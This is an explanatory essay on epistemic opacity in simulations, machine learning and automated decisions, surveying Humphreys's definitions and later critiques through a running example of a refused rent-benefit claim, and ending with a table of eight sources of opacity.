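# Epistemic opacity and the wider problem of opacity in automated processes

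## What it means for an automated process to be opaque

An automated process is opaque to a person when some barrier keeps that person from knowing or understanding how the process reaches its result. The barrier may be a trade secret, a technical language, the length of a calculation, or something in the way the process works that no amount of reading would clear up. This is close to the everyday meaning of the word. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that people call a thing opaque when it is hard to see through and, probably by metaphor, when it is hard to understand. Epistemic opacity is a narrower, philosophical term. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, used it with computer simulations in mind, for the case in which a person does not know all the elements of a process that matter to its result. Later writers have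 applied the term to artificial intelligence and to older institutions such as workshops, markets and governments.

### Steps, programs and models

A process turns an input into an output through steps. In a benefit office, the input is a claim form with the household's income, rent and savings, and the output is a decision to pay or refuse. A step is one operation at a stated level of detail. Adding up the household's income is a single step for a caseworker but may take a computer thirty additions. Beisbart shows that a whole simulation run is one computation at the coarsest level of description, yielding an approximate solution to some equations, while at a finer level every call of a function built into the programming language is a computation. Whether a person can check every step therefore depends on the level of detail used to define a step.

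An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that fixes what happens at each step, and a program is an algorithm in a form a computer can carry out. A simulation, in the narrow sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), is a program that a computer runs to explore, step by step, roughly how a mathematical model behaves, often because nobody can solve the model's equations exactly. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, insisted that a file of code is a simulation only while it runs. The distinction matters because someone can read a four-page program in an hour without having looked at any of the hundred million operations a run performs.

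Nobody writes down the numbers that determine how a learned model behaves. Engineers choose a general form, now often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each add up weighted numbers from the previous layer. A training procedure then adjusts the weights over many passes through past examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that this procedure, which students in a first course often program, is not mysterious, and locates the opacity in the trained network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) partly disagrees, arguing that something about the learning remains opaque even with full access to the learning mechanism. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a person can fully understand the training procedure and still not know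 why it produced these particular weights.

To survey a process is to go through its steps from input to output and check that each one is right. The usage goes back to Thomas Tymoczko, who in 1979 called a mathematical proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it. Beisbart takes this to mean checking it by hand. A process is surveyable in principle if some suitably placed and trained person could survey it. One person with a week, a hundred clerks with a year, and an imaginary reader who never tires could survey very different things, so calling a process surveyable is not very informative unless the writer states which limits apply.

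### A refused claim

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. A computer processes her form, and she receives a refusal letter that gives no reasons. She tells a friend, "I cannot see why I was refused." How the office reached its decision determines both what she means and what would help her.

The decision may rest on a secret rule. In this case, the office rejects anyone with savings above 6,000 euros but does not publish the limit, perhaps because it fears that people would move their money before applying. The claimant has 6,200 euros. The rule is a simple comparison of two numbers, and the official who signs the letter knows it. When the claimant says "I cannot see why", she means that nobody will tell her, and the office could remove the opacity by telling her the limit.

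Or the office may have published everything, both the regulation and the program. The regulation runs to sixty pages of cross-references, and the program is in a language she has never learnt, so more disclosure would not help her. When she says "I cannot see why", she now means that she cannot understand what the office has published. A welfare adviser can, and after an afternoon's work he shows her the paragraph on accounts she still holds jointly with a former husband.

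In another version of the case, the calculation is too long to check. The law grants help to households that are likely to run short of money over the next five years, and the office estimates this by simulation. Its program generates 10,000 possible futures for the household, with job losses, pay rises and rent increases drawn at random, and follows each one month by month. The office pays if the household runs short in at least 3,000 of them. This claimant's household runs short in 2,860. The program is public and four pages long, and the adviser understands every line. But 10,000 futures of 60 months each, at some 200 arithmetical operations a month, come to 120 million operations. A clerk who checked one every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 167 years, and the claimant has a month to appeal. Here "I cannot see why" means that nobody, including the adviser and the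 official, can go through the whole calculation in time. The imaginary reader who never tires could do so, since each operation is plain arithmetic, but might still be unable to tell her whether a slightly higher rent would have changed the result. Beisbart uses a similar case, in which a scientist has checked every computation in a simulation, to argue that checking the steps is different from grasping how they fit together.

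Finally, the office may have no rule of its own. It has trained a small neural network on 200,000 decisions its caseworkers made over the past ten years, and it refuses any claim that scores below 0.5. The claimant scores 0.41. The network has 5,000 weights, so computing a score takes roughly 10,000 multiplications and additions, which the same clerk could check in less than four working days. The clerk would then know that 0.41 is the network's correct output for this form, but would still have no reason to give her. A value of 0.73 in the middle layers, for example, corresponds to nothing in benefits law. Here, "I cannot see why" means that nobody has stated a reason, in the office or anywhere else, and that the numbers do not translate into one.

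The small network is an artificial example. Widely used models have so many weights that length and lack of meaning occur together, and a vendor may also keep the weights secret. Length and lack of meaning are still separate problems, because a faster checker would solve only the problem of length. In a review of Humphreys's book *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Thagard found much the same distinction between processes that run too fast for people to follow in detail and processes in which no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs. The second description doesn't quite fit neural networks. A trained network does follow an explicit algorithm, which is its arithmetic, but it has no rule stated in terms of savings, rent and need.

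The same refusal can also be opaque to one person and clear to another. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes this idea from Humphreys and adds that different people need to know different things about a system. Knowing a network's weights would not help many of them. If the office posted the claimant a printout of all 5,000 weights, she would have the full network but still not understand the refusal.

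### The history of the term

Sherry Turkle in 1997 and Di Paolo and colleagues in 2000 both remarked that simulations are hard to see into, but Beisbart, who lists their remarks, traces the philosophical debate to Humphreys. Humphreys first wrote about the matter in a 1994 essay on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer feeds random numbers into a calculation to find out the properties of a mathematical model. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, explains why this mattered beyond physics. Researchers in artificial intelligence were then developing connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, and critics could object that these were inscrutable. But physicists used Monte Carlo simulations even though some were inscrutable in practice, so inscrutability need not make a method useless as a source of knowledge.

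The term "epistemic opacity" is usually dated to 2004, when Humphreys published *Extending Ourselves*. HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, says he coined it that year. In the book he called many simulations opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies that wording to simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, and notes that some algorithms are opaque only to some of their users.

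In 2009 Humphreys defined opacity as relative to an agent and a time. He also defined a stronger form, essential epistemic opacity, which an agent cannot overcome because of the kind of being it is. He argued that the situation was historically new, because before the 1940s no one could automate the steps from a theory to its applications so that people lost all access to the details of some of them. He dated the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods on electronic computers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) dates his last step to 2021, when he described deep neural networks as representationally opaque, a label that fits the 0.73 in the benefit office's network.

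### Smith, Babbage and Schliesser's question

Humphreys's claim of novelty concerns theoretical science. Elsewhere, people had long depended on processes they could not follow. In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin workshop where the men work under one roof and an onlooker can watch each operation. He later remarked that the number of people involved in producing a day-labourer's ordinary belongings "exceeds all computation". Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, also discussed the division of labour in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). One of his examples was the set of huge mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised in revolutionary France. Many human computers each did a small piece of the arithmetic without needing to understand the rest, while a few accomplished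 mathematicians oversaw the whole.

Schliesser, a philosopher who also writes on the history of economic thought, connected these two to Humphreys in a series of blog posts. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, he reads Smith's remark about the day-labourer as an early observation of epistemic opacity. He reads Prony's tables as the opposite case, because a master mathematician could in principle have checked every step, even though the people who did the steps worked blindly. On this reading, Babbage modelled his engine on the tables, and the history of computing began with a machine whose principles were transparent to a trained mind. That would explain why opacity was slow to become a central topic in computing.

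A footnote in Schliesser's (2026) *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, a post on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, notes that automated processes as Babbage conceived them are sometimes surveyable, in fact or in principle, and that Smith recognised that this is not always so. Prony's computers were dispersed, as a market is, yet their work was apparently open to checking, so the difference is not simply that the pin workshop is under one roof and the market is not. Schliesser's *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* accordingly concludes that neither Smith nor Babbage had it quite right, and that the difference depends on trade-offs between the value of the output and the cost of checking the steps. In the case of the benefit office's simulation, nobody will pay a clerk for the 167 years it would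 take to check one claim for rent. Schliesser allows that in some cases the obstacle lies in the process itself, and no budget would remove it.

Schliesser's own working definition has two features that Humphreys's lacks. The check must come in time to be useful, and the person who needs it is the decision-maker or responsible agent, meaning whoever must answer for the result. A reader of the post on language models objected that he did not know how his refrigerator, his phone or milk pasteurisation worked either. Schliesser replied that whether a process is opaque depends on the responsible agent and the circumstances. Another reader said the test is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause, as a dairy can when a batch of milk spoils. These replies answer the refrigerator objection, but Schliesser's definition fits the benefit office poorly. The official who answers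 for the refusal can see the secret rule in full, so by that definition nothing is opaque. The Stanford Encyclopedia also counts the people subject to a result among those to whom a process can be opaque. This broader definition is better for opacity in general, because the narrower one excludes the claimant's complaint from the start. Schliesser's definition suits a different worry, that no one behind a decision may be able to account for it.

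He remarks in another footnote that what he calls "Humphreys opacity" is only one kind of epistemic opacity. More commonly, "epistemic opacity" refers to Humphreys's notion and "opacity" to the broader category. Read literally, the 2009 definition implies that the claimant faces epistemic opacity in every version of her story, including the one with the secret savings limit, because each time there is something relevant that she does not know. Whichever names are used, it is therefore unclear whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is one barrier among several, alongside secrecy and lack of training, or the lack of knowledge that all of them cause.

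It is also unclear what makes a process surveyable. If Schliesser is right about Prony's tables, a process can be surveyable even when the work is divided among many people. A process with few steps may still leave important questions unanswered. A clerk could work through an entire small network in four days and still be unable to tell a claimant whether the office was right to refuse her claim.

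## Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity and its critics

Humphreys wrote in 2004 that most steps of many simulations cannot be directly inspected and verified. He also described the opposite condition, transparency, to which Greif draws attention in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is transparent to people who can break it down into modular steps that are methodologically acceptable "both individually and in combination with the others". A physicist who solves an equation on paper and can defend every line has this kind of access to the result.

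In 2009 Humphreys distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense of opacity:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t just in case X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if". The basic definition is much broader than the 2004 passage, which referred to most steps in a process. Under the basic definition, a process is opaque to an agent if even one element is unknown to them, whether or not anything prevents them from knowing it.

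### An agent, a time and the relevant elements

Both definitions make opacity a relation between a process and an agent. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof may count a step as part of the theorem's justification, while another finds it so trivial that it could be left out. Greif adds that agents differ at two levels. Individuals vary in what they already know about a process and what they want from it, and whole populations have limits on the amount, kind and complexity of information they can handle. The word "nature" in the definition of essential opacity refers to these population-level limits.

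Only the basic definition mentions a time, and San Pedro explains the difference in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024). Whether a process is opaque in the basic sense depends on the agent's "state of knowledge", which can improve until the agent knows everything relevant. Essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes do not change. It is therefore a special case of basic opacity that learning cannot remove.

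Under Humphreys's definition, a simulation is essentially opaque to a person who cannot check all of its operations, even if any single one is easy to check. A benefit office clerk, for example, can check any one operation of the office's rent simulation but not all of them.

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" has caused the most trouble. Humphreys said only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. He compared this to the long-standing question of whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and output to know that its display represents something real.

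### In principle and in practice

Whether any process is essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means. Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems and had imagined a future computer that calculates everything "in no time at all". Stöckler had written that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. Humphreys called such suggestions "a philosophical fantasy". He pointed out that a prediction, unlike a deduction, must arrive before the event, so the time a calculation takes on a real machine affects whether it is a prediction.

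Humphreys insisted on human limits because of what he called the anthropocentric predicament. Scientists now depend on computational methods that exceed human abilities, but people still have to understand and evaluate those methods. If machines did all of science, one could ignore human capacities. For now, people and machines share the work, so an account of scientific knowledge has to address what people can follow.

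Humphreys accepted some arguments about what is possible in principle, namely those showing that some knowledge is impossible even in principle. Otherwise, he wrote, the question is which idealised picture of the knower suits the purpose, and he compared this to some economists' move from hyper-rational agents to more realistic ones. The sentence meant to support this point most directly, a comparison with seeing atoms, is garbled in print. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, suggest that one of its two uses of "in principle" should read "in practice".

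In the same article, Durán and Formanek consider what "impossible" could mean. On the standard reading in epistemology, anything that involves no contradiction is possible. A person could check 120 million additions, or 120 trillion, without contradiction, so no finite calculation would be essentially opaque to anyone. Metaphysical possibility, meaning what a thing's essence allows, would require an agreed account of human essence, and philosophers have disputed the notion since Aristotle. Physical possibility means consistency with the laws of nature, but this requires choosing a theory, because Newtonian physics and relativity permit different things. Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which something is possible if human beings can do it in finite space and time with finite mental capacities.

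The rent simulation shows how much still depends on the choice of agent. Checking it is logically and physically possible, but one clerk would not live long enough to finish, while 2,000 clerks could do it within the month that the claimant has to appeal. The simulation is therefore essentially opaque to a single person, although the only obstacle for a large enough office is the expense.

Humphreys made the stronger claim that no human "or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. He is clearly right about a calculation of 10²⁰ operations, which is well within a supercomputer's reach. Eight billion people working at the clerk's pace would need about 17,000 years to finish it. He also distinguished this from a large scientific collaboration in which no single member understands everything, writing that the sources of opacity in computational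 science are very different.

Even so, "essential" opacity need not be permanent. Greif reads it as lasting only as long as the agent has no realistic way to overcome a given set of real-world constraints. Humphreys similarly wrote that if mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations exactly, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque.

### How finely to cut the steps

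Beisbart finds the 2009 definition unclear in two respects. Knowing an element of a computation could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct, and Humphreys did not specify which he meant. He also did not say which elements are relevant. Relevance cannot depend only on the agent's interests, because then no process would be opaque to a person who did not care about it.

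Beisbart turns the complaint about relevance into a dilemma, which the rent simulation can illustrate. Suppose the simulation is divided into its 10,000 futures, in each of which the household either runs short or gets by. Every result is clearly relevant, but an official can read them all in a day or two, so the process hardly looks opaque. If the simulation is instead divided into its 120 million arithmetical operations, nobody can know them one by one, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. If the program computes every future separately, one wrong addition can alter the result of at most one future, and this claimant missed the threshold by 140 futures. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque under the definition. Humphreys's 2004 concession that ignoring some details can increase understanding makes the problem worse.

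Durán and Formanek had already proposed a reading that, in Beisbart's view, escapes the dilemma. They first argue that a process with *epistemically* relevant elements is a justification as well as a sequence of causes and effects. The justification is comparable to an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, though it need not be deductive. The relevant elements are the steps of that argument.

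They then divide knowing the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them. An agent lacks access if the computer generates and discards steps faster than she can follow, or if she cannot hold them in memory. Even with full access, she may be unable to survey the steps by checking each one against a set of rules. Borrowing from the debate about mathematical proofs, they call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and a person can check it in finite time. They add that the exact amount depends on the agent, a necessary qualification because every completed computation is finite.

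On their final definition, a process is opaque to X at t if and only if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Read literally, this requires both failures, so a process would not be opaque to someone who had a complete printout of it that was too long to read. But their discussion makes clear that either failure is enough. Their definition of essential opacity gives the right result, because it requires only that it be impossible to both have access to the steps and be able to survey them.

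They describe a program that displays "hello world" as an example of a process that is *not* opaque. If a programmer knows the hardware, including the processor's basic circuits, and writes the program in machine code (the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly), she can justify every step of its execution. She doesn't need to trace every circuit each time it operates. If she knows how a half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits) works, she can accept its result as justified and treat its internal workings as a single step. Justifying every step of a more complex program would take her too long.

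If a half-adder can count as one step, a programmer who understands a multiplication routine could presumably treat that as one step too, and then a routine that solves an equation, until an expert on the whole system had hardly any steps left to check. Beisbart's summary of the repair avoids this problem because its test is whether a person can check the correctness of the whole computation by hand. The simulation is opaque by this test however it is divided, since steps small enough to check by hand are too numerous to get through, and combining them into fewer, larger steps makes each one impossible to check by hand. The test improves on the 2009 definition, but it is stricter than the "hello world" example suggests.

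Durán and Formanek argue that good evidence of a process's reliability can justify its results even if nobody can survey the process, a view they call computational reliabilism. They reject Julian Newman's claim that well-designed software avoids opacity, but they do not conclude that people should distrust simulations.

### Susan

Beisbart objects that the repair only restates the problem of verification, which is to show that a program computes what it was meant to compute, or in simulation scientists' phrase, that it is "solving the equations right". If a process is opaque whenever nobody can check it by hand, then calling a simulation opaque just means that nobody can verify it by hand. Scientists have long known this, which is why they test programs on problems whose solutions they already know. Beisbart also notes that even a complete check would justify the outcome only on the assumption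 that the equations fit the world and the initial conditions are right.

A definition can be good even if it picks out a familiar problem, so the charge does not show that Durán and Formanek are wrong about anything. A case that is plainly opaque even though the checking is complete would count against their definition, and Beisbart offers one.

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's huge number of computations and has checked that they are correct. He argues that she may still not grasp how the computations are connected. Suppose a variable v is greater than 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was greater than 0.8 and two other variables were each greater than 0.1. Susan may know all these values without knowing that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened under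 different conditions, for instance if one computation had gone wrong. She knows only the calculation that took place, so she would have to calculate again or know the model well enough to anticipate the result.

The example of v is not entirely convincing. To check a step, Susan has to apply the program's rule to the values that went into it, so she can hardly miss that those values produced the result. Her difficulty is more plausible over many steps, because she can confirm a million of them one by one without knowing which early ones made the outcome high or low. This objection does not affect the point about what would have happened otherwise, and most of the argument depends on that point.

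A defender of the narrower definitions might answer that Susan's trouble is real but should have another name. Humphreys wrote that opacity may lead to a loss of understanding, which makes the loss an effect of opacity rather than part of it. Beisbart replies that a technical definition of an everyday word should stay close to its everyday meaning, since writers will otherwise return to that meaning without noticing. He cites the philosopher Cyrille Imbert, who calls simulations opaque partly for a reason unrelated to the number of steps: they draw on experts from different fields, none of whom can understand the whole. Beisbart's argument is reasonable as a point about vocabulary, but writers can still use "epistemic opacity" for Humphreys's notion, provided they do not suggest that removing it would make a process understandable.

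### Why 0.44 metres?

Beisbart proposes that opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. This definition falls between Humphreys's two. Ignorance alone does not make a process opaque, because a person may not know something that she could easily find out. Nor does opacity require that knowledge be impossible, because Beisbart wants to allow that people sometimes overcome opacity.

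Beisbart illustrates the proposal with HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office's Hadley Centre that combines models of the atmosphere and the ocean. Gregory and Lowe reported in 2000 that global average sea level in the model rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart asks what it would take to know, and to understand, why the model produced this outcome, not whether the real sea will rise by that amount.

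The process has three layers, and each offers an explanation of the 0.44 metres:

- On the physical layer, the explanation starts from the initial state of the hardware and follows the currents in its circuits by the laws of physics.
- On the computational layer, it follows the calculations that the algorithm prescribes, assuming that the hardware works properly.
- On the representational layer, it starts from the initial state of the model's climate and follows the laws built into the model, assuming that the program solves the equations closely enough.

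The physical and computational explanations contain far too much detail for anyone to know, but scientists can know the representational one. They know the initial state and the model's equations, and verification can give them good grounds for thinking that the program solves those equations as intended. So knowing why the outcome arose is not especially difficult.

Understanding why it arose is much harder. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that a person who understands an outcome can reason about variations on it. A scientist who understood the 0.44 metres could say how the figure would change under a different treatment of clouds, and which change in the initial conditions or the clouds would have given 0.32 metres instead. Nobody can do this unaided, because the equations have no exact solution, approximate solutions take too many calculations, and the hardware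 is too complicated to reason about directly. The large number of steps, which Humphreys emphasised, therefore contributes to opacity in Beisbart's sense, but someone who could reason reliably about the model's climate as a whole would understand the outcome without knowing the steps.

One objection is that scientists can change how a model represents clouds and run it again, as climate scientists regularly do. Beisbart answers that this takes a lot of computing time. One low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours of processor time on a particular chip for each simulated month, so simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. He also argues that scientists who have run a model often enough to develop a feel for it can usually say whether rainfall will go up or down, but not by how much. One group that varied the parameters of HadCM3 wrote that their next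 task was to understand why the changes had made so little difference, which supports his view that scientists can rerun a model without understanding it.

But if slow reruns keep a simulation opaque, then faster computers make simulations less opaque even if nobody learns anything new about them. One could avoid this awkward consequence by requiring the agent to reason without the computer. Beisbart sees some merit in that but leaves the matter open, because the relevant agent today may be a person and a computer working together.

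In his final definition, opacity is a matter of degree. An application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose, once they have set the method up and used it for the first time. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. Since the definition concerns methods in general, it also applies to laboratory experiments and machine learning.

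### Degrees, and opacity without a limited agent

San Pedro argues that Humphreys's definitions also allow opacity to come in degrees. A process can become less opaque to an agent as she learns more about it, and it can be more opaque to her than to a better-informed colleague. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but the agent's capacities set a level below which it cannot fall. San Pedro leaves open how to measure these degrees.

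His example of reducing opacity is a swinging pendulum. If θ is the angle from the vertical, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the pendulum, the motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this equation as one that standard methods cannot solve, so that a computer has to approximate the motion step by step. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 5 degrees the two differ by about 0.1 per cent, and at 60 degrees by about 21 per cent. If θ replaces sin θ, the equation has the exact solution

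θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. Anyone with the relevant mathematics can follow the derivation from beginning to end. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and occasionally remove it, so simulations are not *necessarily* opaque to human beings.

He anticipates the objection that a problem with an exact solution no longer needs a computer simulation. He replies that simulation in the broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model, and that even an exact formula has to be turned into a table of numbers before anyone can plot it. This reply leaves part of the difficulty unresolved, because Humphreys defines opacity as belonging to a particular process, and the step-by-step calculation for large swings is as opaque as before. The scientist has replaced that calculation with another process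 that answers a narrower question.

The pendulum example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because large swings do have an exact solution, using elliptic functions that few people outside mathematics and physics know well. How opaque the pendulum is therefore depends partly on which functions the agent is comfortable with. This supports San Pedro's general point about degrees of opacity better than his own use of the example does. He also raises the possibility that the expert knowledge that simplifies a problem may itself be opaque, in which case the expert has only moved the opacity elsewhere.

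All these accounts assume that opacity has something to do with an agent's limitations. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that this is not always true. He observes that opacity is usually explained by an agent's nature or lack of technical skill, or by a failure to follow good practice. But some opacity in simulations and machine learning, he argues, neither arises from such limitations nor changes with them, so they cannot explain it. He calls these instances agent-neutral and agent-independent.

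A case of this kind might arise if the rent simulation took its random numbers from electrical noise and kept no record of them. Once the run was over, nobody could reconstruct the 10,000 futures. A reader who never tired or made a mistake would be no better placed than the claimant, because the information would no longer exist. Humphreys's definitions would still apply, since there would be relevant elements that no agent knows or can now find out. But it would be misleading to explain this by the nature of the agent, because a better-trained or faster agent would not help. Alvarado's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how people explain opacity and hope to cure it than as a demonstration that Humphreys's definitions leave cases out.

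### Where the definitions disagree

Some cases count as opaque under one definition but not another. For example, an official at the benefit office keeps the rulebook on her desk but has never opened it. Under Humphreys's basic definition, the office's decisions are epistemically opaque to her because she does not know some of the relevant rules. They are not opaque to her under any other definition, because she has access to the rules and could survey and understand them that afternoon.

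The secret savings limit is opaque to the claimant under the basic definition, and also under Durán and Formanek's, because she has no access to the step that decided her case. It is not essentially opaque to her, since the office could tell her. Under Beisbart's definition it is not opaque, because his standard is the average expert who has set the method up, and that expert can see at once why savings of 6,200 euros led to a refusal. Beisbart observes that whatever is difficult for experts will also be difficult for laypeople. But some processes are difficult only for laypeople, and his definition does not cover them.

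In the office's other two methods, the length of a computation does not determine how well someone can understand it. Nobody at the office can survey the rent simulation, so it is opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. Yet a computer can repeat the run in about a second, so an adviser who may use one can find out almost immediately whether a higher rent would have changed the decision. Once the clerk has checked the small neural network, it is no longer opaque to him in Durán and Formanek's sense, but he cannot say what would have raised the score from 0.41 to 0.5 without running it again. Under Beisbart's definition, both methods are opaque if the agent has to reason unaided, but much less so if the agent may use the computer. The network also gives no stated reason for its score, which is a further problem, closer to representational opacity.

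These cases also show that opacity, under Humphreys's basic definition, is the agent's ignorance and not the barrier that causes it, which may be secrecy, lack of training or the length of the process. Essential opacity is narrower, because it depends on what the agent is able to know.

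## The kinds of opacity in automated decisions and the place of the epistemic kind

Writers on automated decisions mostly sort opacity by its cause, because the cause determines what would remove the opacity. Humphreys's basic definition covers ignorance from any cause, so it is of little use for distinguishing these kinds.

Many later writers start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which distinguishes three kinds of opacity:

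- A company or public body deliberately conceals how its system works.
- Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, which most of the people affected by a system do not have.
- A machine-learning system combines a great many variables in ways that do not match how people reason and find meaning.

Schliesser complains in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that Burrell never defines opacity. He counts the mismatch between machine and human reasoning as a variant of Humphreys's notion. Burrell does come close to a definition early in her article, when she calls a system opaque if the people who receive its decisions rarely have a concrete sense of how or why it reached them. She is thinking of the people the decisions are about, whereas Humphreys mostly wrote about scientists.

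Her list has no obvious place for the benefit office's rent simulation, which is public and involves no learning but is too long for even the expert adviser to follow. It also doesn't cover a system that nobody understands as a whole, even though each part is understood by someone.

### Secrecy and lack of training

In cases of secrecy, insiders know how the process works and keep that knowledge from others. The remedy is disclosure, but not necessarily to everyone. The benefit office could reveal its savings limit to a tribunal and still keep it from applicants. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual motives for secrecy: escaping regulation, hiding problems or unlawful conduct, protecting intellectual property, and stopping people from gaming the system. Some concealment is harmless, as when a designer puts a simple screen in front of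 a complicated program.

Outsiders can sometimes get around secrecy by reverse engineering, or working out the rule from the decisions. Mann and colleagues cite attempts on SCHUFA, a German credit score, and COMPAS, an American score for the risk that an offender will reoffend. Applicants could soon find the benefit office's savings limit this way. If they compared letters and found that people with 5,900 euros got help while otherwise similar people with 6,100 did not, they would know the limit to within 200 euros.

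Disclosure can also fail if an office publishes the relevant rule among 10,000 pages of irrelevant records, because the rule remains almost as hard to find as before. Mann and colleagues classify this as concealment if the office did it on purpose and as complexity if it did not.

Lack of training is a different obstacle, because the information is available but the person cannot understand it. The claimant with her sixty pages of regulation is in this position, and her lawyer or the official who supervises the program may be too. The legal scholar Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, calls this a literacy gap and warns that people who oversee decisions may defer to technical authority they cannot assess.

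Teaching the claimant to program would close the gap in a year or two. An adviser who translates for her is quicker. If he shows her the paragraph about joint accounts, she can see for herself why the office refused. If he only tells her that the refusal was correct, she has a good reason to believe the result but understands it no better. Mann and colleagues list both tailored explanations and deference to experts as strategies, and acknowledge that deference means accepting the opacity.

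### Too many steps, or too many specialists

A process can be too long or complicated to follow, even for people who have the program and the training to read it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call such systems opaque in practice. They object to describing every practical human limit as illiteracy, because a competent engineer may face more connections than anyone could examine. Developers also retrain some models every few weeks or months, so a new version may arrive before a reviewer could finish examining the old one.

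Mann and colleagues separate two aspects of complexity, the number of elements and the way they interact. The rent simulation is hard to follow because of the number. Interaction can mislead a reader who has only two rules to deal with. Suppose a town pays a housing benefit H and a child benefit C, in euros a month, and reduces each by half the amount of the other:

H = 300 − C/2

C = 200 − H/2

Solving the two equations gives H ≈ 267 and C ≈ 67. If the town now raises the 300 to 330, H rises by 40 and C falls by 20, so families gain 20 euros, not the 30 that a reader of the first rule would expect. The rules are short and not secret, and a school pupil can check the calculation, but a reader can't tell from either rule alone what the change will do.

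More time removes the opacity only where the number of steps is the sole obstacle. Tools help more often. A faster computer can rerun a calculation with a different rent, and a good diagram can show which rules feed into which. Mann and colleagues also recommend simplified explanations, such as one that states which change to the input would have changed the output. Sometimes nothing helps, because the calculation needs more computing power than anyone can supply or nobody kept the records.

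Wood and Rebera reserve "in principle" opacity for systems that no user or developer is in a position to understand. They give three possible reasons: the underlying mathematics or natural laws may not yet be known, a system's layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or a program may rewrite itself while it runs. "In principle" seems too strong for at least two of these, because someone may discover the missing mathematics or laws, and an engineer can make a self-modifying program save a copy of every version.

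Expertise split among groups is another obstacle, and it can arise even in a short, fully public process. Suppose the rent simulation gives part-time cleaners the same risk of losing their jobs as civil servants. An economist took separate figures for the two groups from a labour survey. A programmer merged them because the claim form has only one box for "employed". The lawyer who drafted the regulation assumed that the program would assign a higher risk to insecure work. Each can explain their own part, but nobody can tell a cleaner why the program gives her the same risk as a civil servant.

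Mann and colleagues call this epistemic dependence, meaning that a person relies on colleagues whose work she lacks the expertise to assess. They add that programmers do the same whenever they use someone else's code library. The remedy is coordination, and in the cleaner's case a one-hour meeting might be enough. But coordination makes the process clear to the group, not to each member. The lawyer leaves the meeting knowing that the categories were merged but still unable to check the survey statistics. Some dependence therefore remains, and Mann and colleagues think people may have to accept it.

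### Eight sources

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* identifies eight sources of opacity. It adds lost knowledge, missing tools and a lack of resources to the sources in earlier overviews.

| Source | Example | Remedies that Mann and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A calculation has too many parts or interactions | Simpler models, good programming practice, simplified explanations |
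| Foreign representation | A network's internal numbers match no familiar concept | Mapping them to concepts, coining new concepts, or using a readable model from the start |
| Missing skills and background knowledge | A claimant cannot read a program | Education, explanations for that audience, deference to experts |
| Missing tools | Nobody has built the software needed to examine a system | Building and sharing such tools |
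| Lacking resources | Checking would cost too much time, money or computing power | More resources, or a less demanding method |
| Epistemic dependence | A specialist cannot assess a colleague's part | Collaboration, trustworthy expert institutions |
| Lost knowledge | The people who understood an old program have retired | Documentation, training, reverse engineering, replacement |
| Intentional concealment | A vendor withholds its rules | Legislation, open-source software, reverse engineering, whistle-blowing |

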